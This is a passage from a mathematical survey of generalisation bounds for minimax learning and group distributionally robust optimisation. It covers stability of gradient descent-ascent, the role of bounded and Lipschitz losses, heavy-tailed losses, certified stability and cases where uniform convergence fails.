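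$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2N_1N_2/\delta)}n}$$

of its expectation with probability at least $1-\delta$, and so is the payoff of every pair of mixed strategies. For 100 moves each, 10,000 tables and $\delta=0.05$, this is 0.051. The gap for the true payoffs exceeds the gap for the sampled ones by at most twice that.

A continuum can also have a useful cover. Suppose $Y$ is a ball in $d'$ dimensions and $f$ is bounded and Lipschitz in both arguments. Applying the tail bound for stable algorithms at each point of a cover gives a gap of order

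$$L\Delta\Bigl(d'\log n+\log\frac1\delta\Bigr)+B\sqrt{\frac{d'\log n+\log(1/\delta)}n}.$$

The proof requires neither smoothness nor concavity, and at $\Delta=1/\sqrt n$ the rate is $1/\sqrt n$ up to a logarithm. The model can have any number of parameters because only $Y$ needs a cover. With ten dimensions, a million examples and constants set to one, the bound is about 0.15. The bound of Ozdaglar and colleagues is smaller here, at 0.064, but shrinks more slowly as $n$ grows. The slow rates therefore matter mainly when the maximising side has many dimensions.

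### The comparison model

The primal gap concerns only the learned model. Bounding the excess primal risk also requires that $\hat\Phi(\theta^*)$ not be far above $\Phi(\theta^*)$ for the best model $\theta^*$. As with worst-group risk, $\hat\Phi(\theta)$ tends to exceed $\Phi(\theta)$ for a fixed model $\theta$. Ozdaglar and colleagues show that this overestimate can make the excess primal risk large even when the primal gap is never positive.

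In their example, the population primal risk is $\Phi(\theta)=\theta^2/2-\theta$ for $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and the training version is

$$\hat\Phi(\theta)=\Phi(\theta)+\frac{T^2\theta}2.$$

Here $T$ is the sum of the noise in the sample, which is approximately standard normal at every $n$. The training risk is never below the population risk, but training returns $\max(0,1-T^2/2)$, while the best model is $\theta=1$. Ozdaglar and colleagues prove that the expected excess risk is at least 0.02. A direct calculation gives about 0.135, and this value does not shrink as the sample grows.

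A larger sample does not help in this example because the range of $y$ grows in proportion to $n$. In general, Ozdaglar and colleagues bound the upward bias by $4L_yC'/\sqrt n$, where $C'$ is the distance from the starting point to the farthest best response on any training sample and $L_y$ is the Lipschitz constant in $y$ at $\theta^*$. In group DRO the weights are confined to the simplex, and the bias is at most of order $B\sqrt{\log G/n}$.

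### Stochastic gradient descent–ascent

The results so far take $\Delta$ as given. Lei and colleagues compute it for stochastic gradient descent–ascent, which draws one example per step and moves $\theta$ down and $y$ up the gradient at the same time. For a convex–concave loss and $T$ steps of size $\eta$, they prove two bounds on the expected movement:

- Without smoothness, $\Delta\le4\eta L(\sqrt T+T/n)$.
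- With smoothness, $\Delta$ is at most of order $\eta L\,e^{\ell^2\eta^2T/2}\sqrt{(T+T^2/n)/n}$.

The exponential factor comes from a rotation that ordinary gradient descent does not have. On $f=\theta y$, a step takes $(\theta,y)$ to $(\theta-\eta y,\,y+\eta\theta)$, which multiplies the vector's length by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. The distance between two runs grows by the same factor at each step, or by about $e^{\eta^2T/2}$ over $T$ steps. This is about 1.65 with $\eta=1/\sqrt T$, but about $e^{50}$ with $\eta=0.1$ and 10,000 steps, unless the limits on the variables stop the growth first. Gradient descent on a smooth convex loss never increases the distance between two runs if the steps are small enough.

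In the smooth case, about $n$ steps of size $1/\sqrt n$ make both $\Delta$ and the weak gap of order $1/\sqrt n$. Without smoothness, reaching the same rate takes about $n^2$ steps of size $n^{-3/2}$. With 10,000 examples, that means about 100 million steps of size one millionth.

Lei and colleagues also bound the movement with high probability, where the bound allows for runs that draw the replaced example unusually often. For smooth problems that are strongly concave in $y$, they obtain an excess primal risk of order

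$$\frac\ell\rho\cdot\frac{\log n\,\log^2(1/\delta)}{\sqrt n}.$$

One factor $\log(1/\delta)$ comes from the stability of the algorithm and the other from the tail bound.

### Simultaneous updates and full maximisation

*Train simultaneously, generalize better* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2021) compares simultaneous updates with a method that fully solves the inner maximisation before each model update. Lei and colleagues report that the paper's bound for simultaneous updates on convex–concave problems grows exponentially with the number of steps. The proximal point method, which solves a penalised saddle-point problem at each step, avoids this growth and reaches a weak gap of order $1/\sqrt n$ after about $\sqrt n$ steps.

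Lei and colleagues also found an error in the step from stability to primal risk. Farnia and Ozdaglar had treated the maximum of an average as the average of the maxima, which is correct only if $y$ can be chosen separately for each example. It can in adversarial training, where an attacker perturbs each input separately, but not in group DRO. Without that step, according to Lei and colleagues, the stability analysis implies only weak-gap bounds. The argument with the stable best response recovers a primal bound when the objective is strongly concave in $y$.

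Taking turns does not by itself worsen the guarantee. For nonconvex smooth losses and step sizes of at most $c/t$ at step $t$, Lei and colleagues bound the weak generalisation gap of alternating single steps by order

$$\frac{T^{c\ell/(c\ell+1)}}n,$$

and they list the same order for the simultaneous updates of Farnia and Ozdaglar. What matters more is how far the maximising side moves before the model responds.

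Ozdaglar and colleagues give an example in which full maximisation has an expected primal gap of 1/2 at every sample size:

$$f(\theta,y;z)=\Bigl(\frac\theta{n^2}-z\Bigr)y-\frac{y^2}{2n^2},\qquad z=\pm\frac1{\sqrt n}.$$

The last denominator is printed as $2n$, but the result requires $2n^2$. One step of full maximisation can reach a training primal risk of zero by fitting the noise exactly. A few small simultaneous steps keep $y$ near zero, so the noise has little effect on the model. However, the example favours methods that take few small steps, because training starts at the best model, $\theta=0$.

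They also trained generative adversarial networks on handwritten digits, approximating full maximisation with ten discriminator steps per generator step. Simultaneous training produced images that looked better to them by eye, and a discriminator with smaller weights.

### The trade-off between stability and accuracy

A generalisation bound is useful only if the algorithm also fits the training data. As described earlier, Bassily and colleagues prove that a $\Delta$-stable algorithm can have a training error of order $Lr^2/(n\Delta)$ above the minimum, where $r$ is the radius of the parameter set. Their construction requires $\Delta$ to be at least $r/\sqrt n$. Repeating each of its examples extends the result to more stable algorithms. With $K$ axes and $n/K$ copies of each example, flipping the sign on one axis replaces $n/K$ examples and can move the model by at most $n\Delta/K$. Averaged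 over the signs, the training error is at least

$$L\left(\frac r{\sqrt K}-\frac{n\Delta}{2K}\right)$$

above the minimum. Choosing $K=(n\Delta/r)^2$ gives $Lr^2/(2n\Delta)$ again, now for $\Delta$ between $r/n$ and $r/\sqrt n$, provided that the model has at least $K$ dimensions.

If the stability term in a bound is proportional to $\Delta$, balancing it against this training error makes both $\Delta$ and the total of order $1/\sqrt n$. Bassily and colleagues point out that a stability term that shrinks more slowly than $\Delta$ cannot give the rate $1/\sqrt n$. The table shows the consequences when all other quantities stay fixed, omitting logarithms of $n$ and the sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$.

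| Error measure and assumptions | Stability term | At $\Delta=1/\sqrt n$ | Total at the best $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak gap, Lipschitz loss | $L\Delta$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Primal risk, smooth and strongly concave in $y$ | $(1+\ell/\rho)L\Delta$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Primal risk, $G$ fixed corners | $L\Delta\log G$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Primal risk, smooth and concave in $y$ | $C\sqrt{L\ell\Delta}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{-1/3}$ |
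| Primal risk, Lipschitz loss | $L\sqrt n\,\Delta$ | constant | $n^{-1/4}$ |

With a million examples and constants set to one, the totals in the last column are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.032. Halving these errors takes four, eight and sixteen times as much data, respectively.

These slower rates come from the proof method rather than from a limit on what can be learned. Algorithms that use each example once can minimise the population objective directly, and have long achieved a strong gap of order $1/\sqrt n$. Bassily and colleagues reach nearly the same rate with algorithms that reuse data. Like Zhou and Bassily, they train in rounds with growing penalties.

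Their proof does not bound the strong gap of the intermediate outputs. In each round, the average output over possible samples is a fixed pair, and by Jensen's inequality its strong gap is at most the weak gap of the algorithm. The actual output lies within about $\sqrt n\,\Delta$ of that average. In early rounds this distance may be large, because the output serves only as the next reference point. In the last round the penalty is so strong that $\Delta$ is of order $r/n$ and the distance of order $r/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. Such a penalty would normally cause a large bias, but by then the reference point is already close to the solution. For an accurate solver, the strong gap is of order

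$$\frac{Lr\,\log^{3/2}n}{\sqrt n}$$

in any dimension, without smoothness or strong concavity.

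## What the bounded-loss and Lipschitz assumptions do

Nearly all the guarantees so far assume that the loss lies between 0 and $B$, and many also assume that it is $L$-Lipschitz in the parameters. The bound $B$ limits how far a sample average can deviate from its expectation and how much one example can shift the group weights. The Lipschitz assumption means that the loss changes by at most $L$ times the distance the parameters move. Stability bounds apply this to the distance the parameters move when one example is replaced, and covering arguments apply it to the distance between a model and the nearest point of the cover.

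### Where B and L enter

The table omits constants and takes $n$ examples in each group.

| Bound | Terms with $B$ | Terms with $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of one fixed model | $B\sqrt{\log(G/\delta)/n}$ | none |
| Gap over a ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions | $B\sqrt{(d\log(Lr\sqrt n/B)+\log(G/\delta))/n}$ | only inside the logarithm |
| Gap of an algorithm with argument stability $\Delta$ | $B\sqrt{\log(G/\delta)/n}$ | $L\Delta\log(G/\delta)$ |
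| $\Delta$ of ordinary regularised training | none | $L/(n\mu)$ |
| $\Delta$ of group DRO with a model penalty | $\sqrt{B/(n\mu)}$ | none |
| $\Delta$ of group DRO with an added entropy term | $B/(n\sqrt{\mu\nu})$ | $L/(n\mu)$ |

With a single distribution, a bound on the excess risk need not depend on $B$. If $\Theta$ is a ball of radius $r$ around $\theta_0$, we can subtract $\ell(\theta_0;z)$ from the loss on each example $z$. The same model minimises the training loss, every model's excess risk is unchanged, and the new loss lies between $-Lr$ and $Lr$ however large the original loss was.

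With several groups, subtracting the loss at $\theta_0$ changes the problem, because the group with the largest $R_g(\theta)-R_g(\theta_0)$ need not be the group with the largest risk $R_g(\theta)$. Group DRO has to compare the groups' losses themselves, so it cannot use the subtraction to cancel their noise. This is also why $B$ appears in the stability bound for group DRO but not in the one for ordinary regularised training.

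### Common losses

Consider linear predictors $\langle w,x\rangle$ with $\|w\|_2\le W$ and $\|x\|_2\le X$, as before. For labels $y=\pm1$, the logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy for two classes, is

$$\ell(w;x,y)=\log\bigl(1+e^{-y\langle w,x\rangle}\bigr).$$

The quantity $y\langle w,x\rangle$ lies between $-WX$ and $WX$, so the loss is at most $\log(1+e^{WX})$ and at least $\log(1+e^{-WX})$. The difference between these limits is exactly $WX$. Hoeffding's inequality depends only on this difference, so one can set $B=WX$ in the sampling terms. The gradient with respect to $w$ has length

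$$\frac{\|x\|_2}{1+e^{y\langle w,x\rangle}}\le\frac{X}{1+e^{-WX}}<X,$$

and therefore $L=X$.

With $X=1$ and ten groups of 1,000 examples, the bound for one fixed model is 0.055 for $W=1$, 0.55 for $W=10$ and 5.5 for $W=100$. A model that always predicts a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, so the guarantee is already weak at $W=10$.

Without a limit on the weights, the logistic loss is still $X$-Lipschitz but no longer bounded. If a linear classifier separates the training data, scaling up its weights $w$ keeps lowering the training loss, so no minimiser exists. The loss on any new example it misclassifies grows in proportion to the length of $w$.

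A quadratic penalty by itself limits the norm of the weights. At $w=0$ every logistic loss is $\log2$, so the minimiser of the worst-group training loss plus $\frac\mu2\|w\|_2^2$ satisfies $\|w\|_2\le\sqrt{2\log2/\mu}$. For $\mu=0.001$ this bound is about 37, so $B$ is about 37 instead of 1 unless the learner also confines the weights to a smaller ball.

For the squared loss $(\langle w,x\rangle-y)^2$ with responses $|y|\le Y$, the constants are $B=(WX+Y)^2$ and $L=2X(WX+Y)$. Both are finite only if the responses are bounded. With $W=X=1$, raising $Y$ from 1 to 10 raises $L$ from 4 to 22 and $B$ from 4 to 121.

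| Loss | $B$ | $L$ | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero–one | 1 | none | no |
| Squared | $(WX+Y)^2$ | $2X(WX+Y)$ | yes |
| Logistic, $\Vert w\Vert_2\le W$ | $WX$ | $X$ | yes |
| Logistic, no limit on $w$ | infinite | $X$ | yes |
| Logistic, clipped at $C$ | $C$ | $X$ | no |

The zero–one loss can be used in the fixed-model and VC bounds, which assume only that the loss is bounded by $B$. Clipping cross-entropy makes it bounded and keeps it Lipschitz, but also makes it non-convex, and the stability proofs for regularised training need convexity. Sohoni and colleagues can clip the loss because their proof uses uniform convergence, which does not require convexity.

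In a neural network, even the Lipschitz condition holds only if the weights are bounded. For the two-layer model $abx$ with scalar weights $a$ and $b$, the derivative with respect to $a$ is $bx$, which grows with $b$. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) reports that analytical bounds on the stability constant are vacuous even for small networks.

### One group with large losses

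Zhou and Bassily use one $B$ and one $L$ for all groups. Suppose nine groups of 1,000 examples have losses between 0 and 1, and a tenth has losses between 0 and 20. A common $B=20$ gives every group a margin of 1.09. With a separate limit $B_g$ for each group, the nine groups' margins fall to 0.055, but the tenth's stays at 1.09 and can still determine the overall bound. If the tenth group's training loss is 0.5 and the other groups' is 0.9, the bound on the worst-group risk is 1.59, set by the tenth group. Reducing that group's margin to 0.055 would take 400 times as many examples from it.

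The stability proof for the regularised saddle point also works with separate constants. Replacing an example of group $g$ moves the model by at most

$$\Delta_g\le\frac2{n_g}\left(\frac{L_g}\mu+\frac{B_g}{\sqrt{\mu\nu}}\right).$$

However, the same penalties apply to all groups. Zhou and Bassily set both in proportion to $\max(L,B)$, so in the example the tenth group makes the penalties, and the bias they cause, 20 times as large for every group. The noise added for privacy does not grow, because the larger constants would let one example move the model further, but the stronger penalties offset this.

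Rare large losses are harder to detect. Suppose that in one group the loss is 5,000 on one example in 5,000 and 0 on the rest, so the group's risk is 1, while every other group has risk 0.5. A sample of 1,000 examples from this group has an 82 per cent chance of containing no large loss, in which case its training loss is 0 and it appears to be the best group. If the sample does contain one, the training loss is at least 5, and group DRO concentrates on the group because of one or a few examples.

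### Clipping and rescaling

Clipping the loss at $C$ replaces $R_g$ by $\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\min(\ell,C)$. This lowers the risk by at most $\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\ell^p/C^{p-1}$ for any $p>1$, so the bias is small if $C$ is large and the $p$-th moment is moderate. But clipping can change which group is worst. For example, the loss might always be 0.5 in group 1, while in group 2 it is 100 on 1% of examples and 0 on the rest. The risks are then 0.5 and 1. Clipping at 10 lowers the risk of group 2 to 0.1, and training then concentrates on group 1. Examples with a loss above $C$ also have zero gradient, so the hardest examples stop influencing the model.

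These problems do not arise when the learner clips the loss only to evaluate a finished model on fresh data. If $\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\ell^2\le1$ in every group, clipping at $C=\sqrt{n/\log(G/\delta)}$ keeps the bias below $1/C$. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, then gives a total error of order $\sqrt{\log(G/\delta)/n}$. For ten groups of 1,000 examples each and $\delta=0.05$, $C$ is about 14.

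Dividing each group's loss by a constant $c_g$ makes the ranges comparable, but the learner then minimises $\max_g R_g/c_g$ instead of $\max_g R_g$. Take $R_1(\theta)=\theta$ and $R_2(\theta)=10(1-\theta)$ for $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The worst-group risk is smallest at about $\theta=0.91$, where both risks are about 0.91. After division by 1 and 10, the minimum moves to $\theta=0.5$, where the original risks are 0.5 and 5. Rescaling is reasonable if the two losses have different units, such as days in hospital and euros. If both measure the same harm, rescaling gives too little weight to the group that can lose more.

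### Losses with finitely many moments

Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Stability beyond bounded differences*, replace the constants $\gamma$ and $B$ by functions of the examples. Replacing $z$ by $z'$ in the training data changes the loss at any test point by at most $H(z,z')$, and the losses of a trained model at $z$ and $z'$ differ by at most $J(z,z')$. Both functions may be unbounded, as long as their $p$-th moments are finite for some $p\ge2$. For one distribution, their theorem implies that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap is at most of order

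$$\|H\|_1+\Bigl(\sqrt n\,\|H\|_2+\frac{\|J\|_2}{\sqrt n}\Bigr)\sqrt{\log\frac1\delta}+\Bigl(n^{1/p}\|H\|_p+n^{1/p-1}\|J\|_p\Bigr)\delta^{-1/p}.$$

The last term accounts for the possibility that a single extreme example dominates the average. In a simulation of ridge regression with heavy-tailed noise, Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues found that the gap had a polynomial tail. At all large thresholds, raising the threshold by 50% made the gap only about 1.6 or 2.4 times less likely to exceed it, depending on the noise. With an exponential tail, this ratio would keep growing as the threshold increased.

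The condition allows $H$ to depend only on the two exchanged examples. With the squared loss, the change in loss at a test point also grows with that point's response. Ridge regression with unbounded responses therefore does not satisfy the condition as stated, although it is the paper's test case.

The theorem covers one distribution, but we can extend it to $G$ groups by fixing the other groups' data and taking a union bound. The factor $\delta^{-1/p}$ then becomes $(G/\delta)^{1/p}$, so the polynomial term grows by a factor of $G^{1/p}$. With a thousand groups, that is about 5.6 for $p=4$ and 32 for $p=2$.

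How much this matters depends on $p$. If the moments of $J$ and all constants equal one, and there are ten groups of 1,000 examples each with $\delta=0.05$, then with four moments ($p=4$) the polynomial part of the sampling error is 0.021 and the part with the square root of the logarithm is 0.073. The polynomial part becomes the larger one only beyond about 7,000 groups. With two moments, the polynomial part is 0.45 for ten groups and 4.5 for a thousand. The proved constants are less favourable, with a factor of 31 on the logarithmic part at $p=4$.

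Lighter tails weaken the bound's dependence on $G$. *Algorithmic Stability Unleashed* (2024) allows sub-Weibull losses, whose tails fall at least as fast as $\exp(-t^\alpha)$ up to scale. The extreme-example term then grows like $\log^{1/\alpha}(G/\delta)$.

The factor $G^{1/p}$ is essentially unavoidable in a two-sided bound. If the probability of a loss above $t$ falls like $t^{-p}$, the largest of the $nG$ losses is about $(nG)^{1/p}$, and this one example raises its group's average by $(nG)^{1/p}/n$. For a fixed model, this error is harmless because it makes the training loss too high rather than too low.

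In the harmful direction, a fixed model needs only two moments and no union bound. Since $e^{-x}\le1-x+x^2/2$ for $x\ge0$, the average of non-negative losses has a light lower tail. If $h$ is the group with the largest population risk, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R(\theta)-\hat R(\theta)\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_{P_h}\ell(\theta;z)^2\log(1/\delta)}{n_h}}.$$

For the group with one loss of 5,000 in 5,000 examples, this margin is 5.5, compared with 194 from Hoeffding's inequality.

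### Stable algorithms with unbounded losses

Bousquet and colleagues suggested that their moment theorem might extend to unbounded losses. The newer proof of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen shows how this can work when $\gamma$ itself stays bounded. In that proof, $B$ enters only through a sum of independent terms, one for each training example. Bounding this sum with the inequality of Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues gives a gap of order

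$$\gamma\log\frac1\delta+\|J\|_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}n}+n^{1/p-1}\|J\|_p\,\delta^{-1/p},$$

without the factor $\sqrt n$ on the stability term. Regularised regression with the absolute error and bounded features is an example. It has $L=X$ and $\gamma$ at most $2X^2/(n\mu)$ however extreme the responses are.

Group DRO does not have this advantage, because an extreme response also shifts the group weights. Repeating the saddle-point argument with $J(z,z')$ in place of $B$ gives

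$$H(z,z')=\frac{2L}n\left(\frac L\mu+\frac{J(z,z')}{\sqrt{\mu\nu}}\right),$$

provided that $J$ bounds the difference for every model in $\Theta$. This fits the finite-moment theorem, but the factor $\sqrt n$ returns. If both penalties have strength $t$, the bias is of order $t$ and the stability term of order $1/(t\sqrt n)$. For a fixed number of groups and a fixed $\delta$, the excess-risk bound is then of order $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for bounded losses, up to logarithms.

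### Stability that depends on the data

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker describe two relaxations of uniform stability. Data-dependent stability, from Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018), averages the change in loss over training sets. On-average stability also averages over the test point. Both bound the expected gap, so they can be applied to each group separately, but bounding each group's expected gap does not bound the worst-group gap.

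Kutin and Niyogi instead allow large changes on rare samples, which still gives tail bounds. When the other groups' data are fixed, however, these exceptions might be concentrated on particular values of those data. If exceptions have probability $\varepsilon$ overall, Markov's inequality implies that their conditional probability given the other groups' data exceeds $\sqrt\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\sqrt\varepsilon$. A union bound over the groups therefore still works when $\varepsilon$ is exponentially small. Fan and Lei introduced pointwise stability in 2024, which also lets sensitivity vary between points. Dewasurendra notes that pointwise stability yields bounds for stochastic gradient descent. A tail bound of this kind would carry over if its condition held with the other groups' data fixed.

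### Certified stability

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker compute stability instead of deriving it. Their software tracks an interval for every parameter through training. These intervals contain the values that training would produce on any dataset that differs from the observed one in at most $k$ examples. Passing a test point through them gives upper and lower bounds on its loss.

The method checks whether the loss is bounded, instead of assuming that it is, by running the computation with $k=n$. Gradient clipping helps keep the result finite. One experiment takes 200 steps of size 0.05 and clips gradients at 0.1, so no parameter can move by more than 1, whatever the data.

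Stability near one dataset does not bound the gap for other samples. The method therefore also computes the stability of datasets at distance $k$ from the observed one, discounts it by $e^{-\beta k}$ and takes the largest value, $\Gamma$. Replacing one example changes $\log\Gamma$ by at most $\beta$, so McDiarmid's inequality applies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected gap is at most

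$$\Gamma\exp\left(\beta\sqrt{\frac n2\log\frac1\delta}+\frac{n\beta^2}8\right).$$

With $\beta=1/\sqrt n$ and $\delta=0.05$, the exponential is 3.9 at every sample size. In tests ranging from two-dimensional toy data to classification heads on language models, the resulting bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other provably valid ones, but they loosened as networks grew deeper.

This theorem bounds the gap averaged over training samples, for one distribution, so a union bound cannot extend it to the worst group. An appendix also bounds the gap of the actual model, using the 2002 bound of Bousquet and Elisseeff. Here $B$ is the certified range of the loss, and $\gamma$ is the most that the loss at any point can vary across all possible training sets. Fixing the other groups' data and replacing $\delta$ by $\delta/G$ extends this bound to several groups, but it is rarely useful. With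 10,000 examples in each of ten groups and $\delta=0.05$, the bound multiplies $\gamma$ by 327. For a loss range of 1, it is informative only if the loss at each point varies by at most 0.003 across all training sets, and an algorithm that meets this condition learns almost nothing.

### Bernstein conditions and faster rates

With extra structure, the sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$ can disappear from the excess risk on one distribution. The Bernstein condition requires that, for some constant $b$ and every model $\theta$,

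$$\mathbb{E}\bigl(\ell(\theta;z)-\ell(\theta^*;z)\bigr)^2\le b\,\bigl(R(\theta)-R(\theta^*)\bigr).$$

Under this condition, models that are nearly as good as $\theta^*$ have nearly the same loss as $\theta^*$ on most examples, so their losses on the sample give an accurate comparison. If the loss is $L$-Lipschitz and $\lambda$-strongly convex, then for a model at distance $a$ from $\theta^*$, the left side of the condition is at most $L^2a^2$ and the excess risk is at least $\lambda a^2/2$. The condition therefore holds with $b=2L^2/\lambda$.

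Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, combine this condition with uniform stability. For such losses, any minimiser of the training risk has an excess risk of order

$$\frac{L^2}{\lambda n}\log n\,\log\frac1\delta$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The theorem does not carry over to group DRO, because it requires the model to nearly minimise the training risk of the distribution in question. A group DRO model is usually a compromise that minimises no single group's risk.

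A small example shows that the faster rate itself can fail. Let groups 1 and 2 have the losses

$$\ell_1=(\theta-1)^2+1+z,\qquad\ell_2=(\theta+1)^2+1+z,$$

where $z$ is a fair random sign and $\theta$ lies between $-1$ and 1. For either group alone, the noise does not depend on $\theta$, and training finds the best model exactly. The worst-group risk is smallest at $\theta=0$, but group DRO returns $\hat\theta=(\bar z_1-\bar z_2)/4$, where $\bar z_1$ and $\bar z_2$ are the mean signs in the two samples. Its excess worst-group risk is $2|\hat\theta|+\hat\theta^2$, or about $0.56/\sqrt n$ on average. No condition on each group separately can exclude this error, so it also limits the use of even faster single-distribution results, such as the rate of $1/n^2$ up to logarithms that Zhu, Li and colleagues derive in *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate Õ(1/n²)*. A faster rate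 remains possible when one group is clearly the worst at the optimum, because the problem near that point involves only one distribution.

Another theorem of Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy does extend to several groups. It needs only stability and a bounded loss, so one can apply it to each group with the other groups' data fixed. For any $\eta>0$ chosen in advance, a union bound gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

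$$R(\theta_S)\le(1+\eta)\hat R(\theta_S)+c\Bigl(1+\frac1\eta\Bigr)\Bigl(\gamma\log n+\frac Bn\Bigr)\log\frac G\delta,$$

where $c$ is a constant. If the worst-group training loss is near zero, the sampling error is of order $B/n$ instead of $B/\sqrt n$. For ten groups of 1,000 examples with $B=1$, $\delta=0.05$, $c=1$ and negligible $\gamma$, a training loss of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.030 at the best $\eta$, compared with 0.083 from the usual sampling term. At a training loss of 0.1, the figures are 0.15 and 0.17. The difficulty is to obtain a small training loss and a small $\gamma$ together, since Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy note that the regularisation that makes ridge regression stable also raises its training loss.

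## Uniform convergence, stability and adaptive sampling compared

Uniform convergence and stability both bound the difference between training risk and population risk. A learner that can request new examples from any group can instead treat learning as a game between the model and the group weights. This approach bounds the excess worst-group risk without reference to a training risk.

The table compares the rates for $G$ groups of $n$ examples each, or $N=Gn$ examples in total when the learner decides how to divide them among the groups. The parameters lie in a ball of radius $r$. The rates omit constants and logarithms of $n$, $L$ and $r$, and the last row omits all logarithms.

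| Kind of bound | Rate | What it requires | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed model | $B\sqrt{\log(G/\delta)/n}$ | Loss in $[0,B]$ | Gap of a model chosen without the data |
| Uniform convergence, VC class | $\sqrt{v/n}+\sqrt{\log(G/\delta)/n}$ | Zero–one loss, VC dimension $v$ | Gap of every classifier in the class |
| Uniform convergence, $d$ parameters | $B\sqrt{(d+\log(G/\delta))/n}$ | Bounded, Lipschitz loss | Gap of every model in the ball |
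| Uniform convergence, linear predictors | $Lr/\sqrt n+B\sqrt{\log(G/\delta)/n}$ | Inputs of bounded length, loss Lipschitz in the score | Gap of every predictor in the ball |
| Stability | $L\Delta\log(G/\delta)+B\sqrt{\log(G/\delta)/n}$ | Bounded, Lipschitz loss, argument stability $\Delta$, independent groups | Gap of the model the algorithm returns |
| Regularised group DRO | $(Lr+B)\log(G/\delta)/\sqrt n$ | As for stability, and a convex loss | Excess risk of the trained model |
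| Adaptive sampling, convex loss | $(Lr+B\sqrt{G\log G})\log(1/\delta)/\sqrt N$ | Bounded, Lipschitz, convex loss, fresh examples on request | Excess risk of the average model |
| Adaptive sampling, VC class | $\sqrt{(v+G)/N}$ | Zero–one loss, fresh examples on request | Excess risk of a random mixture of classifiers |

A uniform convergence bound still holds if the optimiser stops early or a person picks the model after comparing several. Under a stability bound, picking the best of several runs counts as a different algorithm and needs its own analysis.

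### Convex problems where uniform convergence fails

For a convex, Lipschitz loss, the uniform convergence rate contains a factor of $\sqrt d$ that is absent from the rate for regularised training. A better proof could not remove this factor in general, because Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan showed in 2010 that uniform convergence can fail in such problems.

In a simple version of their idea, every example is a list of $d$ random bits $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_d$, and the loss is $\sum_i\alpha_i\theta_i^2$ for $\theta$ in the unit ball. The best model is $\theta=0$, whose loss is always 0. A given bit is 0 in all $n$ training examples with probability $2^{-n}$, so if $d\ge2^n$, then with probability at least 63 per cent some bit $j$ is 0 in all of them. The model with $\theta_j=1$ and zeros elsewhere then has a training risk of 0, the same as the best model, but a population risk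 of 1/2.

A penalty on the length of $\theta$ solves the problem. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) shows more generally that a strongly convex penalty makes training stable, and that stability is enough for learning. It also points out that when the loss itself is strongly convex, minimising the training risk works without any penalty, but still not because of uniform convergence.

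This example needs a number of parameters exponential in the sample size. With 20 examples it already takes a million. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced this to a number proportional to the sample size. He starts from a set $W$ of at least $e^{d/8}$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, any two of which have an inner product of at most 1/2. Each example is a random subset $V$ that includes every vector of $W$ with probability 1/2, and the loss is

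$$\ell(\theta;V)=\max\Bigl\{\frac12,\ \max_{w\in V}\langle w,\theta\rangle\Bigr\}.$$

This loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz. At $\theta=w$ it equals 1 if $V$ contains $w$ and 1/2 otherwise, so the population risk at each of these vectors is 3/4. The lowest possible population risk is 1/2, at $\theta=0$. If $n\le d/6$, with probability above one half at least one of these vectors belongs to none of the $n$ training subsets. At that vector the training risk is 1/2, the smallest possible value, and the excess risk is 1/4.

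The same construction gives lower bounds for any accuracy $\varepsilon$. Uniform convergence needs at least order $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which matches the covering bound up to logarithms. For learners that minimise the training risk, Feldman proved a lower bound of only order $d/\varepsilon$. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) showed in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that every such learner succeeds with about $d/\varepsilon+1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithms. With $d=10{,}000$ parameters, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and constants set to one, uniform convergence takes 4,000,000 examples, minimising the training risk takes 200,400, and regularised training takes 400.

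Feldman also found that the problem does not become easier if the loss is smooth, if a computer can evaluate it quickly, or if it includes a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the parameters. A smooth version of the loss still has an excess risk of 1/128 for $n\le d/6$. The penalty is common in practice but is not strongly convex.

Without the Lipschitz condition, training-risk minimisation can fail on bounded convex losses even in two dimensions. Feldman places $m$ points evenly around the unit circle, and each example switches on a random half of them. The loss is 0 except close to the points that are on, where it rises steeply to 1. If $m$ is much larger than $2^n$, some point is almost certainly off in all $n$ examples, and a learner that chooses it has a training risk of 0 and a population risk of 1/2. Since $m$ can be arbitrarily large, no sample size rules out this failure.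 Other methods solve this problem with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

These failures also occur in group DRO. If one group has Feldman's loss and every other group has a constant loss of 1/2, the worst-group risk equals the risk in the first group.

### Minimising the training risk too closely

In Feldman's problem, $\theta=0$ also minimises the training risk, so the failure might come from an unlucky choice among models with the same training risk. Feldman asked whether the failure persists when the minimiser is unique. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, prove that it does. For every $n$ they construct a convex, 1-Lipschitz loss with $d=6n$ parameters for which the training risk has a single minimiser. With probability at least one half, this minimiser and all models whose training risk is within order $n^{-3/2}$ of the minimum have an excess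 risk above a fixed constant.

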